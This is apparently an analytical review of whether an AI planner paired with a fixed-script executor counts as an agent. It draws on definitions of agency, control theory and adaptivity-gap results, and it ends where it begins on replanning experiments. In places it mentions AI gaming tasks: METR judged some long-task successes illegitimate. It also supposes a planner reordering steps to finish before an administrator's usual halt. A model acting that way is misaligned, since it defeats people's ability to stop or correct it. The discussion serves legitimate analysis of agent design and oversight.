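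On software tasks, the loop can now run much longer before it fails. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the evaluation organisation METR, measures tasks by how long they take a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that an agent using the model will succeed half the time. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), METR puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and METR's estimates have doubled roughly every 129 days since 2023. When METR reviewed runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. METR has not published a horizon for several newer models, including GPT-5.5.

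Wrappers have improved too. Anthropic built a research system in which a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 assigns searches to several agents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Willison reports that in the company's own tests, it outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Much of the gain may come from doing more work, since such systems use about 15 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as a chat, while ordinary agents use about four times as many. The lead agent also saves its plan to memory, because anything beyond 200,000 tokens gets cut off. AutoGPT's prompt similarly advised the model to save information, when the limit was about 4,000 words.

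### How trivial the shell was

BabyAGI is good evidence that the extra program can be short. A venture capitalist wrote its 105 lines in his spare time, and they were enough to make a system that revised its own tasks indefinitely. That count excludes the model and the database, which the program accessed over the internet. AutoGPT needed more code, a search engine, and web pages it could read as text. The model, database, search engine and web pages already existed, so the claim that the shell is trivial to write is well supported for work on a computer.

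Adding a short loop to a good planner doesn't necessarily produce a competent agent. GPT-4 was probably the best model available to the public in spring 2023, and the loop barely helped it on GAIA. An agent has to notice that a result is wrong, work out why, and keep track of the goal while it tries something else. A model can be good at writing plausible plans without being good at any of this. Developers have since trained models specifically to use tools over many steps, so today's agents work partly because of that training and not only because of the wrapper. A planner without it might do no better in a loop than GPT-4 did.

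These programs also don't show how a fixed plan would have performed. Both could revise what they were doing after every step, and the plain GPT-4 in the GAIA tests lacked both AutoGPT's tools and its loop. To measure the effect of revising, researchers would have to keep the model and tools the same and vary only how often the model replans.

The failures of 2023 were a poor guide to how long a planner would remain harmless, because the loop was already written and free to download, and other people were improving the model it depended on. BabyAGI's users could switch models by changing one setting.

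## Tests of agency applied to a fixed plan

Willison defines an agent as a model that calls tools in a loop, which excludes a fixed plan because it has no loop. Other definitions are less clear about fixed plans and often disagree. They can be tested on three possible agents in the database move: the executor alone (the scheduler with its seven commands), the planner alone (the AI that wrote the commands on Friday), and the two together.

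Many definitions of agency exclude the scheduler because it perceives nothing. In 1995, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings proposed a "weak notion of agency", which *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) summarises as autonomy, the ability to interact with other agents, perception of the environment with a timely response, and initiative in pursuing goals. The planner and scheduler together also fail this test. The planner may have read the disk sizes on Friday, but neither part can respond to anything on Saturday. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) also includes perception in its working definition because so much of the literature requires it. This is good evidence of how researchers use the word "agent", but it doesn't explain what perception contributes, or whether perceiving things before the plan starts is enough.

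### Would the plan have been different?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that a system is an agent if it would have adopted a different policy if its actions had affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that blocks the water in a pipe is not an agent, however well it blocks it, because the rock would not change if the pipe were wider.

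Kenton and colleagues use causal models to make this testable. An ordinary causal model has a variable for each thing that happens and an equation for how that variable depends on its causes. They add a mechanism variable for each of these variables, which determines its equation. An experimenter can then change either what happens on one occasion or the rule that produces it.

Their smallest example has a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves as intended with probability p = 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse gets a utility of 1 for finding the cheese and 0 for missing it. The mechanism variables are p, q and the mouse's own decision rule. Its chances are:

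- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

Suppose the experimenter lowers q to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left. If she does this before the mouse settles on a rule, and the mouse knows about it, the intervention is *pre-policy*. The mouse switches to going left and still succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If she does it afterwards, the intervention is *post-policy*. The mouse still goes right, and its probability of success falls to 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30.

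An experimenter can run this test with a real mouse by repeating the trial many times. The mouse can learn the new odds if she moves the cheese in every trial, but it cannot adapt if she moves it in a single trial after it has finished learning. Only its response to the first kind of change, the pre-policy change, counts towards agency.

The experimenter has to choose a change that reverses which direction is better for the mouse. The advantage of going right over going left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 with the original numbers, and the mouse switches only when this changes sign. Lowering q from 0.9 to 0.6 leaves it positive, so the mouse would keep going right and look as inert as the rock. If p were 0.5, the mouse's choice would not affect where it ended up, so changing the cheese would reveal nothing.

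This mouse observes nothing before it chooses and cannot move again if it slips, so it carries out a one-step fixed plan open-loop. Kenton and colleagues still treat it as a standard case of an agent.

The seven commands work the same way. Suppose an administrator swaps the addresses of the two database servers. If she does it on Thursday and tells the planner, the planner writes the commands with the addresses exchanged and the move succeeds. If she does it on Saturday morning, before the script starts, the scheduler exports the empty database and loads it over the customers' records. The scheduler alone fails the causal test, because it would run the script it was given whether or not the addresses had changed. The planner and scheduler together pass, because Thursday's change would have led to a different script.

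Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat, by contrast, isn't an agent. It measures the temperature and responds to it, but if someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. They say the same, in general, of a policy learned by reinforcement learning once training has finished. Such a policy may respond to every observation, but it's frozen, so it doesn't adapt when its actions start to have different effects. Feedback is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for agency in this sense, since a planner with a fixed-plan executor can have agency without it.

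The verdict on frozen policies is harder to apply to language models, because the AI that wrote the script probably had frozen weights too. If its policy is the whole mapping from prompts to outputs, news of the swapped addresses is just another input and the mapping hasn't changed, so the AI fails the test, as the thermostat does. If the policy is the script, which the AI chose for this job after reading about these servers, the policy did adapt. Treating the script as the policy seems more natural here because the script determines everything that happens over the weekend. But the mathematics doesn't require this choice, and Kenton and colleagues accept that whether something counts as a decision depends on which variables the modeller includes.

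### The planner without an executor

A system can respond to changes in the world without choosing its outputs for the effects they have. Kenton and colleagues test for this by removing the choice's effect on the outcome. In their example, a mouse chooses which way to go to reach some cheese. If its choice no longer affects where it ends up, the location of the cheese should stop affecting its choice. A system that keeps adapting after this change wasn't adapting to bring about that outcome.

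Applying the check to the planner would mean telling it both that the addresses have changed and that nobody will ever run the script. A planner that chooses scripts for their real effect on the database would then have no reason to correct the addresses. Ngo's planner for hypothetical situations would correct them anyway, because its task is to write a script that would work if someone ran it. By this test, Ngo's planner isn't an agent with respect to the actual database, though it may still be one with respect to the score that its internal model gives the script. The test makes the distinction Ngo was trying to draw in 2021 fairly precise.

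The distinction is fragile, though, as another example in the paper shows. Some researchers had proposed scoring a content recommender by the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than by real clicks, so that the recommender would have no incentive to shift people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually fit such a model to records of how people reacted. If people started reacting differently to what they were shown, the predictions would change, and so would the recommendations. The recommender would then be adapting to its own influence on people, which the proposal was meant to prevent. A planner that scores plans in a simulation could have the same problem if the simulation includes the people who will read the plans.

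### Counting the creator

The planner and scheduler pass the causal test only because the system includes whatever wrote the plan. Kenton and colleagues allow this in other cases. A thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent. The same is true of a frozen policy together with the training that produced it.

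One objection is that this definition counts too many things as agents. A toaster together with its engineers would count as an agent, and so would the rock if a plumber had picked it to fit the pipe. Kenton and colleagues concede that having to consider the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they reply that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from that process, and that a definition that reveals this is useful.

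This answer correctly explains where the toaster's apparent purpose comes from, but it doesn't settle which boundary to draw. For safety, it probably helps to ask how recently the creator could adapt and how soon it could do so again. The toaster's engineers finished years ago, whereas the planner finished on Friday afternoon and anyone with access can call it again in seconds.

Drawing the boundary of an agent too tightly can lead an analyst to miss agency. In a common design for reinforcement learning, one component (the critic) estimates the reward that each possible action would bring, and another (the actor) picks the action with the highest estimate. The critic's objective is accuracy, and the actor's is to follow the critic. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, pointed out that a reasonable-looking diagram of this design can treat only the critic as an agent. Anyone who analysed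 incentives from that diagram would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings, because the two components together choose actions for the reward they bring. Kenton and colleagues get the right answer either by modelling two agents or by merging them into one. Someone could make the same mistake about a planner that "only writes text" and a scheduler that "only runs commands".

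In another of their models, people can override a system's decisions. An agent that knows how the overrides work will generally do worse if it ignores that knowledge, so its decision rule depends on the overrides. A planner can also take overrides into account before anything runs, even though open-loop execution prevents the system from responding to them later. If the administrator usually halts scripts just before the shop switches servers, a planner that scores plans by whether the move gets finished has a reason to put that step earlier.

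### Recovery from interference

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations from a much broader set of starting points, and keeps doing so despite disturbances along the way. For example, a program can compute the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414. Similarly, if someone removes a few walls from a half-built house at night, the builders put them back the next day. A satellite isn't an optimizing system, because after a push it stays in its new orbit.

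The fixed script behaves more like the satellite. If someone deletes a thousand rows from the new database after the load, the scheduler still switches the shop on with those rows missing. An agent loop might well compare the two databases and reload the missing rows.

The planner and scheduler together can reach the goal from many initial states, because the planner would have written different commands for a different Friday. But once the script exists, a change that it doesn't account for can put the goal out of reach.

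A fixed plan can still absorb some disturbances without observing them. Flint's simplest optimizing system is a ball in a valley, which rolls to the bottom wherever it starts. Steps in a plan can work the same way. If a plan to load data onto a new disk begins by erasing the disk, its previous contents make no difference. Flint treats robustness as a matter of degree. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. A fixed script with well-chosen steps is therefore a weak optimizing system, robust against the disturbances those steps remove.

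The planner by itself resembles the square-root program. Its search may converge on a good plan from many starting guesses, and might recover if someone corrupted an intermediate plan. But the search aims to produce a finished text rather than to move the database.

Flint would probably be suspicious of testing the parts separately. He considers whether a person's liver is an optimizer working towards a high bank balance, since the person couldn't earn money without it. He thinks the question has no answer, just as it makes no sense to ask whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. He allows that some systems do divide clearly, such as a robot and the vase it moves. Kenton and colleagues see a gap in his account because it leaves open which part of an optimizing system is the agent.

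Flint also doesn't equate optimizing systems with agents. A tree is an optimizing system because it grows a new trunk after someone cuts it down, but he doesn't count it as a goal-directed agent. His test is still more useful than the causal test for predicting what happens when somebody tries to stop a plan. If someone pulls out a network cable, the fixed script won't reach its goal unless the planner prepared for that on Friday, because the script can't find another route itself.

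### Judging by behaviour alone

Someone who can't inspect the machinery has only its behaviour to go on. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculate the probability that a system is an agent from its inputs and outputs. They compare two kinds of explanation. A *device* explanation describes the outputs directly as a function of the inputs. An *agent* explanation names a goal and assumes that the system usually picks good actions for reaching it. Let M_d be the probability that the device explanations, weighted and added together, give to the observed behaviour, and let M_g be the same for the agent explanations. With even odds at the start, Bayes' rule gives

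P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

One test compared two explanations for how a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device explanation was that a table chose each move from the previous move and the kind of cell in front. The agent explanation was that the triangle was heading for one of the balloons, with some rate of mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was more than 200 million times as probable as the agent explanation. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation was about 940 times as probable. The agent explanation also won when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36, because a device would have had trouble getting there at all.

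The triangle had no goals in any of these runs. It was a pure executor of moves the experimenters chose, yet the method classified it as an agent whenever those moves led efficiently to a balloon. A fixed plan therefore passes this test as long as it works. If someone put a wall across the route after the moves were chosen, the triangle would keep bumping into it, and each wasted move would make the agent explanation less likely.

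Orseau and colleagues wouldn't necessarily call it an error to treat a fixed plan as an agent, because they define agency relative to an observer. They say a thermostat is on the borderline because "if it's cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. They also discuss a neural network from AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which plays well even without searching ahead. Saying it wants to win is much simpler than listing its weights. Similarly, someone watching a script of ten thousand successful commands might predict the next one best by assuming the script is trying to move the database. With only seven commands, a plain list is probably as short as a description of the goal.

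Kenton and colleagues criticise the method on both points. In very simple settings, naming a goal can't shorten the description of a behaviour that is already short. And because the method considers only what a system actually does, it can classify an object that behaves perfectly by accident, like the rock in the pipe, as an agent. A planner chose the script, so it isn't accidental, but a record of the commands doesn't show that. To find out, an experimenter would have to change something and see what adapts.

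### Purpose without feedback

The idea that something can be purposeful without feedback goes back at least to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow call behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed towards a goal. They divide such behaviour according to whether signals from the goal modify it along the way. A target-seeking torpedo uses such signals, but a snake striking at a frog does not, because the strike is over before anything the snake sees during it could guide its muscles.

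The snake is a good model for the planner and scheduler together. The scheduler alone is more like a gun, which the essay excludes from purposeful machines because someone can just as well fire it at random. The comparison fits the essay's origins. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which would use tracking data to forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived. In such a system, the predictor does the planning and the gun executes the plan, with nothing to steer an ordinary shell after it leaves the gun.

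The essay is not entirely consistent about this. It also claims that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require" negative feedback, meaning correction based on the remaining error, because signals from the goal are necessary "at some time" to direct it. The words "at some time" probably explain the tension. The snake sees the frog before it strikes, the predictor tracks the aircraft before the gun fires, and the planner can learn about the servers on Friday. All these observations come before the policy is fixed, which is when Kenton and colleagues look for adaptation. Rosenblueth and colleagues still thought continuous feedback was more effective, particularly against a moving target, provided that the corrections didn't overshoot and increase the error.

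The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr went further and treated the plan itself as the source of goal-directedness. In *The Idea of Teleology* (1992), he calls a process *teleonomic* if it owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program, meaning coded or prearranged information that controls the process and leads it towards a goal. *Goal attributions in biology* notes that biologists have used the term in different ways. The program exists before the process starts, so nothing in the future has to cause anything in the present. Mayr accepts that negative feedback often makes such processes more precise, but he denies that it is their essence. He gives more weight to the mechanism that starts the goal-seeking behaviour.

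Mayr distinguishes closed programs, which are fully specified in an animal's genes, from open ones, which take in further information during the animal's life. Much insect instinct is closed. A gosling's program is open because the gosling inherits a tendency to follow a parent but learns from experience which object to follow. The plan's seven commands are about as closed as a program can be.

Mayr also discusses a male turkey displaying to a hen. The turkey's genes guided the development of a program in his nervous system, which now controls the display independently of them. The planner similarly produces a script that can run without it. Since Mayr considers a program's origin irrelevant to its definition, the scheduler with its script seems to qualify as goal-directed without any reference to the AI that wrote it. Under the causal test, by contrast, the scheduler can contribute to an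 agent only if the system includes its planner.

Two of Mayr's remarks weaken this verdict. He once extended the term to artefacts such as loaded dice, but later decided that human artefacts are only analogous to teleonomic systems. This objection applies better to dice than to a script, because dice contain no program and he regards computer programs as strictly equivalent to genetic ones. The stronger objection is his remark that a program always controls a process that must allow for internal and external disturbances. Developing embryos have many devices for correcting deviations. The fixed script has none, so it has a program but lacks the robustness Mayr expected with it.

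### Making plans and carrying them out

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines the systems he is concerned with as those that use models of the world to make plans for achieving objectives, and that also execute those plans. Neither the planner nor the scheduler meets this definition alone, because the planner doesn't execute plans and the scheduler doesn't make them. Together they meet it, since the definition doesn't require any observation during execution.

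This is close to the ordinary understanding of an agent as something that works out what to do and then does it, but it depends heavily on who executes the plan. If the administrator types in the seven commands by hand, she and the AI together make and execute a plan, but she can refuse to type the next command. A definition that treats her like the scheduler would leave out most of what makes the arrangement safer. Ngo's list of what makes a system goal-directed, which Kenton and colleagues cite, includes flexibility along with planning. A fixed plan has no flexibility once it starts, so the planner and scheduler fit Ngo's list only partially at best.

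### Where control sits

One can ask which part of a system holds each piece of control, rather than which part is the agent. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) takes this approach to language-model agents, which it describes as a learned model connected to ordinary software, called the runtime, through a narrow channel of text and function calls. The model proposes actions. The runtime carries them out and usually also handles permissions, memory, retries and the decision to stop. The paper calls control *exogenous* when it sits in software or institutions outside the model, and *endogenous* when the model has learned to exercise it.

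Agency is a matter of degree. Designs range from bounded services such as Drexler's, where people keep the authority to act, to integrated agents, which learn perception, memory and action together. Most current tool-using agents are in between.

The fixed script is hard to classify. The model cannot influence the scheduler once the script starts, which suggests exogenous control, but it also chose all seven commands at once. In an agent loop, the runtime could inspect each command in light of the previous result and block it. If nobody reads the script, the company still controls permissions and the start time but has given the model nearly all the control over what happens.

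The division between model and runtime can also shift without any change to the visible design. As developers train models on long sequences of tool use, the models take over decisions that the runtime used to handle, such as when to retry and when to give up. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that this shift will continue unless someone deliberately resists it. The paper is conceptual and offers no experiments, but the training that developers have added since AutoGPT points the same way. A model that writes a fixed script today may therefore have learned to recover from errors but have no chance to do so. The paper also warns that small improvements to a runtime can unlock abilities that a poor interface had hidden. Even if it is correct that the planner alone isn't an agent, that judgment may be a poor guide to what the planner would do with feedback.

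For the database move with a fixed script, the definitions give these verdicts:

| Definition | Executor alone | Planner alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agency: perceives and responds in time | No | Doubtful: it may read about the servers but can't act on them | No, once the script starts |
| Causal test: would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects | No | Yes, if it chooses scripts for their real effects | Yes, for changes known before planning |
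| Optimizing system: reaches its target despite disturbances | Only for disturbances that the steps wipe out | Possibly, but its target is a finished plan | From many starting points, but with little recovery afterwards |
| Agent or device, judged by behaviour | Can look like an agent while a long plan works | Probably an agent, over many requests | Can look like an agent while a long plan works |
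| Purposeful behaviour (1943) | No, like a gun | Yes, in writing the plan | Yes, without feedback |
| Program-directed process | Yes, though it can't correct deviations | Yes, if its own program directs the search | Yes, with the same weakness |
| Makes and executes plans | No | No | Yes |

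## How much feedback can add

Whether or not a planner and its scheduler count as an agent, they can perform worse when nothing observed during execution can change the plan. Control theorists and computer scientists have several ways to work out how much worse. Depending on the task, the loss can range from nothing to nearly all of the performance possible with feedback.

### When feedback adds nothing

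A fixed plan can do as well as any closed-loop policy if the planner knows the starting state, each action has only one possible result, and the planner's model predicts that result correctly. From the starting state s₀ and the first action a₁, the planner can compute s₁ = γ(s₀, a₁), then s₂ from s₁ and a₂, and so on. An observation during execution would only reveal a state that the planner had already computed. The planner could therefore run any closed-loop policy in the model, write down the actions it takes, and use that list as the fixed plan.

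MIT OpenCourseWare's *Dynamic Programming* (2015) states the standard result that open loop is as good as closed loop in deterministic problems. The reason, according to lecture slides from DTU Compute at the Technical University of Denmark (2025), is that delaying a choice has no advantage when earlier actions fix the state.

Open-loop execution works only under demanding conditions, though. *Acting with Reasoning*, from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes a robot that uses dead reckoning, which means it tracks its position only by keeping count of its own movements. If a wheel slips or isn't quite the right diameter, the errors accumulate until the estimate is useless.

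When results are random, feedback can help even a planner that knows every probability exactly. In *Markov Decision Processes*, Atanasov analyzes a two-game chess match. A player can play timidly, which draws 90% of games and loses the rest, or boldly, which wins 45% and loses the rest. If the match is tied after two games, the players continue until somebody wins a game, so only bold play makes sense from then on.

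If she has to choose both styles in advance, she wins the match at most 43% of the time, for example by playing boldly and then timidly. Timid play works well after a win, because a draw then secures the match, but after a loss it costs her the match because it never wins a game. If she can see the first result, she can keep the plan after a win and switch to bold play after a loss. The switch raises her chances by 0.55 × 0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 0.11, to 54%, which makes her the favourite even though neither style gives her the advantage in a single game.

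### A bound for a single step

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a general limit on what observation can add. They measure control by how much uncertainty it removes. Let X be the state of the system before the controller acts, X′ the state afterwards, and C the action it chooses. The entropy of X,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

measures the uncertainty about the state in bits. It is 0 if the state is certain and 1 for a fair coin. The entropy removed is ΔH = H(X) − H(X′). The mutual information between the controller and the system,

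I(X; C) = H(X) − H(X | C),

is the amount by which uncertainty about X falls when someone learns which action the controller chose. It is zero for an open-loop controller, whose action doesn't depend on the state. The bound is

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open,max + I(X; C),

where ΔH_open,max is the most entropy that any open-loop action can remove.

The proof in their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, is fairly intuitive. Once the controller has observed the system and picked an action, it is in the same position as an open-loop controller facing a narrower range of possible states. The observation reduces the uncertainty by I(X; C) on average, and the action can then remove at most ΔH_open,max of what remains. The open-loop maximum has to cover every possible starting distribution because an observation may leave the system in one where the same action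 works much better.

Suppose the system is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the controller can only keep it or flip it. An open-loop controller removes 0 bits of entropy, because the result is still 50/50 whether it keeps the bit, flips it, or chooses between the two at random. With a perfect sensor, the controller can flip the bit whenever it is 1, so the bit always ends at 0 and the controller has removed 1 bit. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the bit ends at 0 with probability 0.9. The remaining entropy is

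−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47,

so the controller has removed about 0.53 bits. The mutual information is also 0.53 bits, so the controller does as well as the bound allows.

Feedback is valuable here only because the available actions are so limited. If the controller could also set the bit to 0, it would remove the whole bit of uncertainty without a sensor. Similarly, a planner writing a script must know the web shop's current mode to use a command that toggles maintenance mode, but not to use one that turns it on.

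In chaotic systems, by contrast, every available action may increase uncertainty. Touchette and Lloyd study the logistic map, x_{n+1} = r x_n(1 − x_n), where small differences in x grow rapidly from step to step. If a small range of possible x values doubles in width at every step, the controller has to gather at least one bit per step to keep the range from growing. In Touchette and Lloyd's simulation, a controller that observed x and made small changes to r held x near 0.736 for a hundred steps. The erratic motion returned as soon as they switched the controller off.

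### What the bound leaves out

A controller can waste information. The post *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* describes a game in which a computer secretly picks a random string of five bits and a player enters another. If they match, the computer outputs 00000, and otherwise it outputs its own string. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible. With no information, she can reduce it from 5 bits to 4.94, and seeing the first bit lets her reduce it only to 4.85. If she sees four bits and guesses the last, it falls to 2.83, and if she sees all five, she can reduce it to zero. The last bit therefore reduces the entropy by almost three bits, far more than the early ones do. The bound permits this because it limits only the total reduction. A player who sees all five bits but enters the opposite of each one leaves the entropy at 5 bits.

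An outcome can also have low entropy and still be a failure. A script that reliably leaves the new database empty removes all uncertainty about its contents. *Goal directed optimisation requires information* (2026) gives the example of someone who must go out with an umbrella if it's raining and without one if it isn't. Always staying at home guarantees failure, but it counts as excellent open-loop control because the outcome is certain. The Touchette–Lloyd bound therefore doesn't imply that someone who nearly always makes the right choice has looked at the weather. The post proves a similar bound for distance from a goal, with a correction term, and that bound does imply it.

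For plans, the bound's most serious limitation is that it covers only one step. Bania (2019), in *Information based approach to stochastic control problems*, calls the multi-step version "very weak". That version adds up the information the controller has about the current state at each step but leaves out the connection between earlier measurements and the current action, so some strategies may violate it. Bania proves a looser bound for the whole run. Compared with the best open-loop strategy, a strategy can lower the cost by at most ρ(I), where I is the mutual information between all the states and all the actions, and ρ is a non-decreasing function with ρ(0) = 0. So a strategy can't beat the best fixed plan without using some information, but there is no general formula for how much a given number of bits can lower the cost.

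One of Bania's examples helps explain why problems with several steps are harder to analyse. A controller starts one unit from its target and can push twice, but its controls may be wired backwards. If both wirings are equally likely, no fixed pair of pushes does better on average than staying put. A closed-loop controller can give a small push, observe which way it moves, and use the second push to land exactly on the target. A planner that replans after every step, but always assumes that it will observe nothing more, has no reason to make the first push, because that push is useful only for what it reveals.

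### Recovering from errors

Feedback can matter a lot in long plans because small chances of failure compound. If a plan has twenty steps and each independently succeeds 95% of the time, the whole plan succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. If the executor checks each step and retries it once after a failure, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which has probability 0.05² = 0.0025. The whole plan then succeeds with probability 0.9975²⁰ ≈ 0.95.

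This assumes that the second attempt is independent of the first, that the executor detects every failure, and that a failed attempt does no damage. Relaxing the assumptions reduces the gain considerably:

| Arrangement | Chance that all twenty steps succeed |
|---|---|
| No retries | 36% |
| One retry, every failure detected | 95% |
| One retry, 80% of failures detected | 79% |
| One retry, but half of all failures have a cause that defeats the retry too | 59% |

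Steps may also fail for the same reason. If the only possible problem is a wrong password, which makes all twenty steps fail together in 5% of runs, the fixed plan succeeds in the other 95% and retries add nothing.

The executor needs very little information to retry failed steps. A report on whether a step worked carries about 0.29 bits, so twenty reports carry less than six bits. Touchette and Lloyd compare controllers to error-correcting codes, which detect and repair corrupted data. Retrying is a particularly simple version because the repair is always the same, so the planner can write it into the script beforehand.

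Some of the gain doesn't require feedback. If repeating a successful step does no harm, the planner can write every step twice, and the resulting fixed plan of forty steps also succeeds 95% of the time. Feedback then saves only effort, since the executor makes about one extra attempt on average instead of twenty. Copying a file twice is harmless, but loading the same orders into a database twice may duplicate them, so the executor has to check whether the first load worked.

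### The adaptivity gap

Computer scientists have looked for general limits on what a planner loses by settling everything in advance. Dean, Goemans and Vondrák (2008), in *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem*, define the *adaptivity gap* of a problem as

sup_I ADAPT(I) / NONADAPT(I).

Here I is an instance of the problem, ADAPT(I) is the expected value of the best strategy that can react to what it observes, and NONADAPT(I) is the expected value of the best fixed strategy. The supremum (sup) gives the worst case for fixed strategies. A gap of 1 would mean that feedback never helps.

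In their problem, items with known values and random sizes go into a knapsack one at a time, and each item's size becomes known only once it is in. The first item that doesn't fit earns nothing and ends the process. The same mathematics describes jobs of uncertain length that have to finish before a deadline. Scaled to a ten-hour window, one of their examples has three jobs, each worth one point:

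- Job A takes 2 or 6 hours, with equal probability.
- Job B takes 8 hours.
- Job C takes 4 or 9 hours, with equal probability.

The order A, B, C is the best a fixed plan can do. B just fits if A takes 2 hours but overruns if A takes longer, so the plan earns 1.5 points on average. An adaptive scheduler also runs B after a short A, but after a long A it tries C, which fits half the time. It earns 1.75 points on average, 7/6 as much.

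Dean and colleagues proved that this ratio never exceeds 4, regardless of the number of jobs or how their lengths vary. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, found instances where it is about 1.37, up from the previous record of 1.25, so the largest possible ratio is between 1.37 and 4. They focus on a riskier version in which an overrun forfeits everything earned so far, as when a drone's battery dies with all its samples on board. In that version, the largest possible ratio is between 2 and 8.47. Checking the remaining capacity once can raise the expected value to as much as 1.69 times that of the best fixed plan. Observation probably matters more in this version because the scheduler also has to know when to stop.

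A guaranteed quarter of the best possible value limits the share that can be lost, however large the problem gets. It is little reassurance to someone who needs a particular job finished.

Other problems have no such guarantee. Suppose a robot has one attempt at a lock with a random four-digit code, which it can read from a sign when it arrives. A fixed plan has to name the code in advance and works 1 time in 10,000, while a robot that can act on what the sign says always succeeds. With n digits, the ratio between the two success rates is 10ⁿ, so no constant bounds it for all such locks. Nearly every code chosen in advance fails completely, unlike a poor choice in the knapsack problem, which only wastes some room.

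The database move would contain a lock of this kind if the new server generated a random password on Saturday. The script would need one extra line to read the password and insert it into the login command, but no further call to the planner. Most real tasks probably combine features of the knapsack and the lock, so researchers have to measure the loss for actual robots and language models.

### Can an agent always match a tool?

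More options can't make the best available strategy worse. A fixed plan is a closed-loop strategy that ignores its observations, as Atanasov points out. If T is the set of strategies available to a tool, and A is a larger set that contains all of them, then for any measure of value V,

max_{π ∈ A} V(π) ≥ max_{π ∈ T} V(π).

Gwern offers what he calls a "trivial proof" that an agent can match any tool, since it can always do nothing but communicate. He thinks agents are also better at learning, because they can choose which data to learn from. In one toy problem he cites, a learner given random examples needs a number proportional to 1/ε to reach an error rate of ε, but a learner that picks its own examples needs a number proportional only to log(1/ε). For instance, if the task is to find the point on a line where the labels change from "no" to "yes", the second learner can keep testing the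 middle of the remaining interval. Each test halves the interval, so ten tests narrow it about a thousandfold.

The inequality is correct, but it compares the *best* strategy in each set, and developers have to find a strategy by training and search. With ten states, ten actions and four steps, Atanasov counts 10⁴ open-loop strategies and 10³¹ closed-loop ones. Gwern's argument requires enough data for the agent to learn when to hold back and a horizon long enough for it to benefit from exploration. He concedes that agents are harder to build and may need much more computation to train, though he expects them to perform better in the end.

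The language models of 2023 often failed to meet these conditions. On the middle level of GAIA, AutoGPT did worse with its tools than plain GPT-4 did without them, and GPT-3.5 did worse in the household games when given advice. A perfect agent would have ignored the tools or advice rather than do worse with them.

Using an option can have a cost. Barak and Talgam-Cohen cite medical tests and language model prompts as examples of observations that take money or time, and *Stochastic Knapsack with Costs* (Barak, Berlin and colleagues, 2025) attaches a cost to running each job. The inequality still holds if V includes these costs, because the best agent would use an option only when the benefit exceeded the cost. But having an option can also have a cost, even when the agent doesn't use it. If an agent has permission to delete a database, the company has to guard against mistakes and stolen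 credentials even when the agent deletes nothing.

Keeping people in charge of the actions also has drawbacks. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which human players choose moves with a program's help. Grandmasters at first used the programs mainly to catch blunders, but by around 2007 the players' errors, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

Whether to let an agent act therefore depends on how much that adds to the best alternative. Suppose the twenty-step job is worth $10,000. Adding one retry per step raises the script's expected value from about $3,600 to $9,500. An agent loop that succeeded every time would add only another $500. If the agent's access also created a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying data worth $1 million, the expected loss would be $1,000, so the company would do better with the script.

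## Experiments on removing or reducing replanning

In 2025 and 2026, several groups ran controlled experiments on how often a planner should replan, mostly with simulated robots. Replanning usually helped, sometimes enormously, but in a few experiments it made little difference or made results worse. Few of these experiments removed all feedback, because the executor often reacts to what it senses even when the planner runs only once.

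### Robot code written once

In *VLCP*, Naouali, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 control a simulated robot arm by writing a short Python program. Every 50 steps, the model received new camera images and the positions of the arm and the objects, then rewrote the program. An episode lasted 500 steps, so the model wrote about ten programs. In the comparison condition, it wrote one program at the start, which ran for the whole episode.

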